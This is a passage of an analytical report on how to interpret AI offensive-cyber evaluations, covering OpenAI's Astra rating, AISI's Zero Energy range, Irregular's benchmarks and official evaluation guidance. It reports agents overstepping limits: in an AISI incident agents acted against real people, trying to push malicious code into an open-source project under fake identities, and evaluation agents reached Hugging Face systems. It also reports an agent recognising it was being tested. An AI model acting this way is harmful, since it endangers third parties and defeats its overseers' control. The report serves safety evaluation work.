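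Showing that a model lacks an ability takes many tasks, since it might have solved the next one. If an agent fails n independent, randomly drawn tasks, the upper limit on its success rate p comes from the same equation as for 15 straight failures, here with a 5% cut-off:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

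| Tasks, all failed | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43% | 35% |
| 15 | 20% | 18% |
| 22 | 14% | 13% |
| 197 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The exact limit for 15 tasks is lower than the 22% given earlier for the same result because the earlier interval allowed a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three allows the whole 5% at the upper end, which suits the question of how capable a model might be.

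Even 197 straight failures would not prove that a model is harmless, because its true success rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried it on 1,000 similar systems might break into 15 of them.

The limits are also too low if the tasks resemble each other. Suppose the 197 tasks came in groups of five, each group on one product, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. They would be equivalent to about 66 independent tasks, and the limit would rise from 1.5% to about 4.5%. Adding tasks doesn't correct weak elicitation, because a model that refuses or runs out of tokens on 15 tasks will probably do the same on 1,500.

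OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more. A result above a danger threshold therefore shows that the model has crossed it, but a result below the threshold doesn't rule that out. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra need not count as Critical in biology because it fell short on all four current tests. OpenAI also tested a version of the model that does not refuse requests, so refusals can't explain that version's low scores. But the conclusion still depends on four tests that each measure the dangerous ability only indirectly.

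### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on 6 August, after a few days of internal testing, and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

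On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later. The most persuasive evidence came from attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents.

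Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked it to adapt the exploit. Astra took another 12 hours to do this, and the adapted exploit worked on the public release. Without that check, the result would have applied only to a weakened browser. Astra needed less than 12 hours to build an exploit for the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control.

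These successes are hard to explain by copying, because Astra found the flaws itself and they were previously unknown. They establish that the model can build zero-day exploits for hardened software, but not that it can do so for "many" critical systems. OpenAI refers to several such evaluations but describes only two, so readers can't tell how many targets the model failed to exploit. OpenAI's short explanation of the rating mentions "many well-protected systems" but doesn't require the systems to be critical or the exploits to cover all severity levels.

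A new internal test called Sandbox Bench adds some breadth, with 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, nearly all with zero-day flaws. Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, into one. McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.012, depending on whether Astra also solved Sol's one target, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. But OpenAI notes that further layers of defence surround such software in its own systems, so breaking into one of these programs is easier than compromising a hardened system.

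Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, is weaker evidence because OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-day flaws.

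noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the new flaws as 39.0% and treats the difference from 100% as a sign of how much newer flaws lower the result. The two figures probably count success differently, however. On the original benchmark, a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts takes control of the program. A score of 39.0% on 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws, which is not a whole number, so it is probably an average over repeated runs. An agent that succeeded in 39% of runs on every flaw would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five. The counting rule could therefore account for most of the gap, with memory contributing much less than the two scores suggest.

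### Irregular's tests of Sol and Astra

OpenAI also had Irregular, the outside security firm, test both models using three test suites. In FrontierCyber, the models attack real products with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has about ten long scenarios in which an agent must plan an attack, carry it out over many stages and recover from mistakes. The third suite has 22 short tasks, each with a single objective.

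Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported Sol's first results. When Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Sol with Astra, FrontierCyber had grown from 197 challenges to 226, and Sol's figures had changed.

| Test | Sol, first report | Sol, Astra report | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
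| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, solved at least once | 22 of 22 | Not given | 20 of 22 |
| Short network tasks, average success | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Short exploitation tasks, average success | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Short evasion tasks, average success | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra's success rate on FrontierCyber was two and a half times Sol's on the same 226 challenges. Comparing it with Sol's first result, from before the set grew by 29 challenges, would make the improvement look fourfold. If Irregular had only added 29 challenges and kept the old results, Sol would have had to solve 15 of them to reach its second score, after solving just one in ten of the original set. Irregular therefore probably also changed some challenges or the agent setup, or the new challenges were much easier.

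The scenario counts alone are too small to distinguish the models. Even if Astra solved everything Sol did and three more, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. The rise in average success rate from 27% to 59% is better evidence, though Irregular does not publish how many attempts it made.

### Difficulty labels that did not predict difficulty

Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expects them to be. Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite.

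Irregular doesn't give the size of the other categories, but the published rates imply very roughly 40 easy, 100 medium and 80 hard challenges. Sol scored three points higher on hard challenges than on easy ones. With those category sizes, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −11 to 17 points, so Sol could be somewhat better at easy challenges than hard ones despite these scores. Astra clearly did better on easy challenges than on the rest, but its nine-point gap between medium and hard is within the margin of error.

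The difficulty labels may reflect what is hard for people more than what is hard for these models. If so, a model's failure on the challenges labelled hardest would be less reassuring. The Elite results do suggest that those challenges are harder for Astra. If it had the same 39% chance on them as on the hard ones, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. Sol, at 17%, would fail all seven 27% of the time, so its failure is only weak evidence that the Elite challenges are harder for it.

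Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That accurately describes its tests, but seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on similar targets. Astra did defeat a browser in Irregular's tests, with one of the browser's main protections turned off. OpenAI's experts, who used more helper agents and allowed web access, saw Astra defeat a hardened browser and operating system. The different results could come from the targets, the setup or both, and Irregular's failures don't cancel OpenAI's successes.

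### Why the stronger model solved fewer short tasks

Sol solved all 22 short tasks at least once, while Astra solved 20. Astra averaged 100% on the network and exploitation tasks, so the two tasks it never solved must have been in evasion, which tests whether an agent can avoid security and monitoring tools. In Irregular's later comparison, the two models' average scores on evasion were almost the same.

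Irregular doesn't explain the two missing tasks. Chance could explain them, since an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run would fail all five runs about a third of the time. So could a different number of attempts. Irregular may also have changed the tasks or the setup, since Sol's averages in two of the three areas were five or six percentage points lower in the second report. These results don't show that Astra is worse than Sol at evasion, and they give little reason to think it is better.

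### Twelve runs on Zero Energy

AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy after Astra's rating, so the results were not part of the evidence OpenAI relied on in September. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network follows many standard defensive practices. Its designers planted no route through it, so the models had to find weaknesses the designers had missed.

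GPT-6.2 Astra solved the task in 12 of 12 runs, without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median. GPT-6 Astra solved the task in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI says that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin quotes a post about the Zero Energy range by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

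A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no usernames or passwords, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company. AISI plans to give the next version two separate starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, which gives a lower limit of 72%, or 62% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Sol failed every run, and if it also had 12, the upper limit for its success rate is about 22%.

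None of these intervals applies to other networks. Zero Energy is only one network, and one success out of one by itself gives a lower limit of only 2.5% for the share of similar networks that the model could defeat. Better reasons to expect success elsewhere are that experts had reviewed the design, nobody had planted a way in, and two models got through. But the simulated company was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would offer more ways in but also give the agent more to search, so it is unclear whether it would be harder.

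The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The result therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rates don't apply to the public versions.

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is reasonable for an attack that begins from a foothold, since better prompts or longer runs could only raise what an attacker might achieve. The results are not a floor for breaking in from outside, because the setup error let the models skip some or all of that work.

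According to Thesis9, AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition of carrying out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. The way the models did their research is fairly good evidence that the attack was new. It is more doubtful that they carried it out from start to finish, because they began partway through. A company that assumes intruders will eventually get a foothold may not care about the difference. But the definition refers to the whole attack, and a successful repeat from outside the network would be much clearer evidence that the models meet it.

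### Setting the burden of proof

How much evidence a developer should demand depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a real danger and F the cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth applying when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should act once danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 5% probability of danger is enough.

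The same reasoning shows how many failures it should take to clear a model. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it would succeed on more than 10% of a certain kind of task, and starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After n straight failures, the probability that the true rate is above 10% is 0.9^(n + 1), which is 19% after 15 failures and 9% after 22. If the developer clears a model only when this probability is below 5%, neither result is enough, and it would need 28 straight failures. If wrongly clearing a model were only as bad as wrongly flagging one, six would be enough. These figures assume that the tasks are representative and the elicitation is strong.

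Precaution is easiest to justify when temporary safeguards could prevent permanent harm. OpenAI could relax its August restrictions if further tests went well, but nobody can undo an intrusion or recover an exploit once criminals have it. Waiting for proof before imposing the restrictions would have meant weeks of internal work with a model that was later found to be able to break out of a browser.

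False alarms can also weaken security. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at launch it limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. It warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive ones. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, the harm from the flaws left unfixed offsets some of the harm that the safeguards prevent. A fair estimate of F has to include that harm as well as lost sales.

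The announcement could also become automatic. Even if a model fails all 15 tasks in a test, the upper limit on its success rate is still 18%, so a developer could say that it "cannot rule out" danger about a model with no hacking ability. The statement is informative only if some achievable result would have ruled the danger out. Developers could make this clear by publishing in advance which results would lead them to clear a model. They also have commercial reasons to err in either direction, since a high rating advertises a model's power but brings restrictions that make it harder to sell.

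Overclaiming can also make later warnings less effective. If companies hear that an AI can break into any network, then learn that the test involved one network, an accidental foothold and no defenders, they may pay less attention next time. AISI's account includes those facts alongside the success rate. The narrower claim, that two models repeatedly compromised a professionally secured network from a foothold inside it, is still a good reason to strengthen defences.

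A model rated below Critical can still compromise real systems. In the summer of 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Preventing such accidents requires isolated test environments and monitoring well before a model can build zero-day exploits.

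## What test results say about real attacks

A test network differs from a real target in some ways that raise an agent's score and others that lower it. Evaluators could correct for these differences if they knew the size of each one. They have measured the main differences that lower scores, but few of those that raise them.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the score | What evaluators have measured |
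|---|---|---|
| No security team responding | Raises it | Very little; a short contest between agents comes closest |
| Standard software defences switched off | Raises it | On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its 157 successes with defences on |
| A flaw certain to exist | Raises it | Only indirectly: GPT-4 solved 11 of 15 mock websites but found one flaw in about 50 live ones |
| A starting point inside the network | Raises it | Not separated from other differences |
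| A small network | Unclear, probably raises it | Not separated from other differences |
| A limited token budget | Lowers it | On AISI's ranges, ten times the tokens improved performance by up to 59% |
| A simple scaffold | Lowers it | With Incalmo, models got into nine of ten networks at least partly; without it, one |
| No skilled human partner | Lowers it | Little; most studies test the agent almost alone |

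The imbalance exists because raising a token budget takes only money, while adding a security team to a test takes skilled people for as long as the runs last.

Test targets are certain to contain a flaw, which could matter as much as anything else in the table. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of test targets, all of which have a flaw it can reach. If only a fifth of real targets have one, its success rate falls to 16%, and it may use its whole budget on each target without a reachable flaw before giving up.

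Forecasters also can't simply add up the measured effects, because they come from different models and tasks, and they interact. For example, longer runs help an agent, but on a monitored network they also give defenders more time to detect it.

### Novices, chatbots and agents

Most tests leave out the person who would use the AI. RAND, a US research institute, has tested people and agents on the same capture-the-flag challenges, and *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares the results. The people included novices and technically skilled users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Most struggled, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how well they did.

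The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to work around hung processes.

That is a striking change in well under a year, but the models were newer and an agent that could run commands had also replaced a chatbot that could only advise. Testing an agent built on an August 2025 model, or a chatbot built on an April 2026 model, would have shown how much each change contributed.

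The claim about novices is also an inference. The researchers ran the agents themselves and reasoned that the prompts were so simple that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. I expect this holds for challenges like these, but it would take a study of novices to show whether they can spot a stuck process or tell a real success from an imagined one.

In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues caution defenders that an agent may quickly exploit a system that is only partly repaired after a break-in. The leftover traces of the earlier attack also affected the test results, because they made the second model's time and cost lower than they would have been on a fresh copy.

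The researchers think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Capture-the-flag results are weak evidence for "many", because the challenges are designed to be solvable and nobody defends them. The researchers want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent's performance against one security team would therefore be a poor guide to its performance against another.

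### Agents against live defenders

One experiment did pit attacking agents against defending ones. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial hacking-practice platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, both using Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders started with full administrator access, while attackers started with only a network address.

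Each match had two teams, which gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. The researchers compared the attackers' success rate with the defenders' under three increasingly strict definitions of a successful defence.

| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Rate | 95% interval | p-value against attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opposing machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% | |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% | 0.019 |
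| Defender also kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% | 0.81 |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% | 0.21 |

The defenders' lead disappears when a successful defence must also keep the machine working, as a company would require. Many defenders had disrupted services by changing settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote login.

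A looser definition would put the defenders far ahead again, because attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines (72%). But the defending agent had fixed nothing on 16 of those 33, so the attackers' failure there was not due to a repair.

The stricter comparisons don't support Balassone and colleagues' claim that the experiment is evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. Under the strictest definition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from defenders ahead by about 4 percentage points to attackers ahead by about 30. Because the interval includes large leads for attackers, the result can't show that the two sides are equal.

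Even the p-value of 0.019 for the loosest definition is too low, because it treats all 46 teams as independent. Both teams in a match faced the same machine, and some machines appeared in two matches. Keeping each machine's results together and randomly swapping the attack and defence labels machine by machine produces a gap as large as the observed one about 13% of the time.

The experiment also does not show how much a live defender reduces an attacker's chances, because every match had one. As a rough check, the published match results show no sign that the defender's repairs helped. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had fixed something and 5 of the 21 on which it had not. This may be because repairs came after the break-in, or because machines with obvious flaws were easier for both sides.

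A 15-minute match is weak evidence about an attack that lasts many hours, and the researchers sometimes had to redirect the agents. Sonnet 4 is also far behind the models of late 2026. The problem with broken services may outlast those limits, because it applies to any defender who lets an agent change a live system. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued similarly in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

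### What companies and agencies have seen

Reports of real attacks include the people, defences and messy conditions that tests leave out. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

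This is good evidence that a capable group found an agent useful against real targets. It doesn't give a reliable success rate, because the attackers picked the targets, people helped at important moments, and Anthropic could observe only what passed through its own service.

The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) covers attacks since September 2026 that used "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds originally written for testing an organisation's own defences. Organisations in several sectors had told the agency of such incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

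According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave attackers speed, thoroughness and low cost, but no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agency partly blamed cheap open models and illegal resale of access to commercial ones. It also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

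That account fits the RAND result quite well, since both concern known kinds of weakness that people can exploit with little skill. It neither supports nor undermines tests in which models build exploits for hardened software, because an attacker who can get in with a forgotten key has no reason to attempt anything harder.

### Why cause and rate are hard to establish

The phrase "a marked rise" gives no rate, and the reports from autumn 2026 are hard to combine into one series. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin (2026) again reported no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand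 flaws in a month. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that went back to September.

These statements can all be true, because attacks that use AI frameworks can increase sharply while remaining a small share of all attacks, and incident reports take weeks to arrive. But someone who quoted only one statement could argue that AI had already changed the threat or that it had not, depending on which one they chose.

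It can also be hard to tell whether a person or an AI agent carried out an attack, because the commands and network traffic that investigators see can look much the same either way. Investigators are most likely to recognise an agent when it uses a known framework and is noisy. The NCSC's finding that agent attacks are noisy may therefore partly reflect which attacks get recognised as the work of agents.

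AI companies have better records of how people use their models. Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses as evidence that malicious and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. But company records do not cover open models running on an attacker's own machines. If attackers move from commercial models to open ones, a company could see misuse of its models fall while total misuse rises.

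Changes in reporting can also create an apparent trend. Suppose 100 AI-assisted attacks happen each month and victims recognise 20 as AI-assisted. After a few public warnings, they recognise 40. The reported number has doubled, although attackers have done nothing differently. Epoch AI faced a similar problem with Mythos Preview, when the count of new vulnerabilities rose just as a large search programme began.

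We can't tell how many attacks AI caused, because there is no comparison group to show how many the same attackers would have carried out without it. Some would have used older automated tools against the same targets, and others would not have attacked at all.

### Capability, frequency and damage

A forecast of harm needs at least three quantities:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × average damage per success

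Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim £50,000. The monthly damage is £1 million. Cheap agents then raise the number of attempts to 5,000, but they are easier to detect, so the success rate halves. Monthly damage still rises to £2.5 million. A better model could double the success rate against each remaining weakness and leave damage unchanged, if defenders had used a similar model to remove half of the weaknesses.

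An offensive evaluation mainly measures an AI agent's chance of success, and only under the conditions of the test. Its cost figures help estimate how many attempts an attacker could afford, but not how many anyone will make. Most tests provide almost no information about damage, because they end when the agent reads a protected file or takes control of a machine. The damage from a real attack depends on whether the intruder wants money, secrets or disruption, and on how quickly the victim can recover.

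In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. These increases are mostly reasons to expect more attempted attacks.

The distinction also explains two NCSC statements made a week apart. On 24 November, describing what attackers were doing with the tools they had, it reported attacks that involved nothing novel. On 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", referring to what the strongest models could do with their safeguards off. AISI has found an open model about four months behind the best models on its single tasks, so attackers may be only a short time behind the strongest models, but nobody knows whether the same lag applies to attacks on whole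 networks.

### Realism and safe testing

Making a test more realistic can make it more informative, but it also gives an agent more opportunity to do harm. AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber ranges because a human attacker would have it. This led to an incident in late July 2026, which the institute disclosed in August.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two ranges, with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

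AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment. Some misconfigured prompts led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. That explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. A general security alarm eventually detected the unusual traffic.

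The ten runs are a poor basis for estimating how often agents behave like this. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Outside experts largely agreed that the main failure was inadequate monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, compared the experiment with that summer's incidents at AI companies. He said the causes differed, but in each case nobody had been monitoring the agents.

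AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, after which most testing could resume. Evaluators now have to justify internet access, which used to be routine in these cyber ranges.

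Cutting off web access during a test helps show whether a model can write an exploit itself, but it makes a low score a poorer guide to what an attacker with documentation, downloadable tools and public exploits could achieve. Evaluators can restore some of that material by giving agents a stored copy of selected sites, but they have to guess in advance what an agent would have looked for.

Some parts of an attack, such as deceiving a stranger or slipping code into software that others rely on, are hard to test in a closed environment because they involve people outside it. Evaluators can hire people to play those roles, but people who know they are in an experiment may be more suspicious than a busy maintainer. In the July incident, agents faced real people who weren't expecting a test. Those people stopped the most serious attempts, though AISI notes that the margin was narrow in several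 cases.

A closed environment may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. AISI describes an agent that worked out from its surroundings that it was being tested, and warns that such an agent may no longer behave as it would in ordinary use. The direction of that error is unknown, because a model might hold back or might attempt things it would avoid if it thought the target was real.

The new controls also make it harder to compare newer models with older ones that had open internet access on the same range. Running one older model under both conditions would show roughly how much the access helped, but would require another set of closely supervised runs.

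## What a study must do to support each kind of claim

The table lists the minimum a study needs to support each of six claims. One verified success can be enough to show that an agent can do something, but showing that the public faces more attacks requires evidence beyond test tasks, however many there are. These minimums apply only if the test environment works and the grader is sound, which evaluators still have to check.

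| | It can do this | It succeeds this often | Model A beats model B | Ability is growing at this rate | It is below a threshold | Public risk has risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task sampling** | Any target that fits the claim | Random draw from a defined population | Same tasks for both; a random draw if the claim goes beyond them | Same population for every model | Random draw from dangerous tasks, including the hardest | Real incidents, plus a trial with people |
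| **Number of tasks** | 1 | About 100 for a margin of 10 points | About 120 to detect a 10-point gap | 100 or more, some of which the newest model fails | 59 straight failures to rule out a rate above 5% | About 80 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 40% |
| **Runs** | One success, with all attempts reported | At least one per task | Five per task for each model | Equal for all models | Several per task, because a rare success counts | One attempt per person |
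| **Information** | Stated, with no answer to copy | Fixed and stated | Identical | Identical over the years | Everything an attacker could have | What attackers really have |
| **Budget** | Any, if stated | Fixed and stated | Equal, at several levels | Equal, at several levels | Raised until the score stops rising, with safeguards off | What attackers can afford |
| **Baselines** | Existing exploits and tools | Standard tools | The other model, tested afresh | Older models, and experts timed on the longest tasks | Proof that the tasks can be solved | People without AI; attack rates from before |
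| **Disclosure** | Transcript, at least to reviewers | How tasks were drawn and dropped | Results for each task | All scores and human times | Failed runs, and a pass mark set in advance | How incidents were counted |
| **Outside checking** | Someone repeats the success | Someone regrades a sample | Someone reruns a sample of both | Someone retimes some tasks | Another team tries to get more out of the model | A second source of incident data |

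Most of the numbers come from the formulas in earlier sections and assume unrelated tasks. The figure of 120 also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. With one run per task instead of five, it would be about 330. The figure of 100 tasks for a growth rate is a judgement, because the precision of that estimate depends as much on how many models the evaluators test and how many tasks are near the newest model's limit.

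Comparing models requires equal conditions, while clearing a model requires the strongest setup. An evaluator who wants to do both should test every model in the same setup, then test the new model again without restrictions.

The claim about public risk needs evidence about people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes what people can do, usually by giving it to one randomly chosen group and not to another. Even a well-run trial can only show that AI helps the volunteers with the tasks they were set. Researchers need incident records to find out whether attackers use that help, and the people keeping those records must count incidents the same way before and after the model appears.

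### What official guidance asks for

CAISI, the US testing centre, complains that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured. Its parent agency, the standards institute NIST, has responded with a series of documents on AI evaluation in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, a draft of voluntary guidance known as AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

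A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, is more relevant to small cyber tests. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions the evaluator picked. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Anthropic's 50 runs on each of 18 Firefox flaws measure benchmark accuracy very precisely but leave generalized accuracy uncertain.

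NIST recommends a family of statistical models, closely related to AISI's HiBayES, that separate variation in scores between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one example, language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, their scores varied more between problems but were more consistent when a problem was repeated, so an evaluator would learn more by adding problems. On the other, repeating the same problems would be more useful. A cyber evaluator could analyse a pilot study this way to help decide whether to build new tasks or run existing ones more times. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 language models and three sets of questions, none of which involved hacking.

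In July 2026 came the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a group of government bodies from ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. It covers many rows of the table:

- Evaluators should state their purpose before they start and define what they are measuring.
- They should choose the number of test items by a power analysis, which calculates how many it takes to detect a difference of a given size.
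- They should run each item several times, report uncertainty and keep full logs.
- They should record whether safeguards were on, and check automatic graders against human judgements.

The network also warns evaluators not to tune prompts on the tasks they use for the final score, and calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, that leaves only eight to 12, which is too few to support strong conclusions. A cyber evaluator would do better to tune prompts on someone else's tasks.

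The document formally excludes tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It also doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, so it doesn't help with sampling vulnerabilities or judging which claims a score supports. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including the checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, whose audit led to the repairs of CVE-Bench. That checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and how developers report their results.

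Guidance on the last column of the table is only beginning to appear. NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses on its website in place of "artificial intelligence".

### The standards nobody outside can read

The US government has its own standard for cyber capability, but outsiders cannot compare it with the table because its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies until 1 August to create a classified benchmarking process. They met the deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework around the benchmarks is not classified, and OpenAI,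 Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

If a model's results meet the secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for access to the model up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch errors.

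Officials have good reason to hide the tasks, since developers could train on them, and some reason to hide the threshold, since a developer could aim to land just below it. They seem to have less reason to hide the number of tasks, how they chose them or the grader's error rate. An attacker could do nothing with those facts, and without them outsiders can't tell whether a rating is based on five tasks or 500.

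### How recent evaluations measure up

Most public evaluations meet several of the requirements, but rarely the same ones. Reporting has improved in at least some government work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, gives 95% confidence intervals for its scores on ExploitBench.

| Evaluation | Requirements it meets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
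| CVE-Bench | Catalogue entries from a stated period; two information levels; repeated runs; public code that outsiders have used | 40 tasks, all rated critical |
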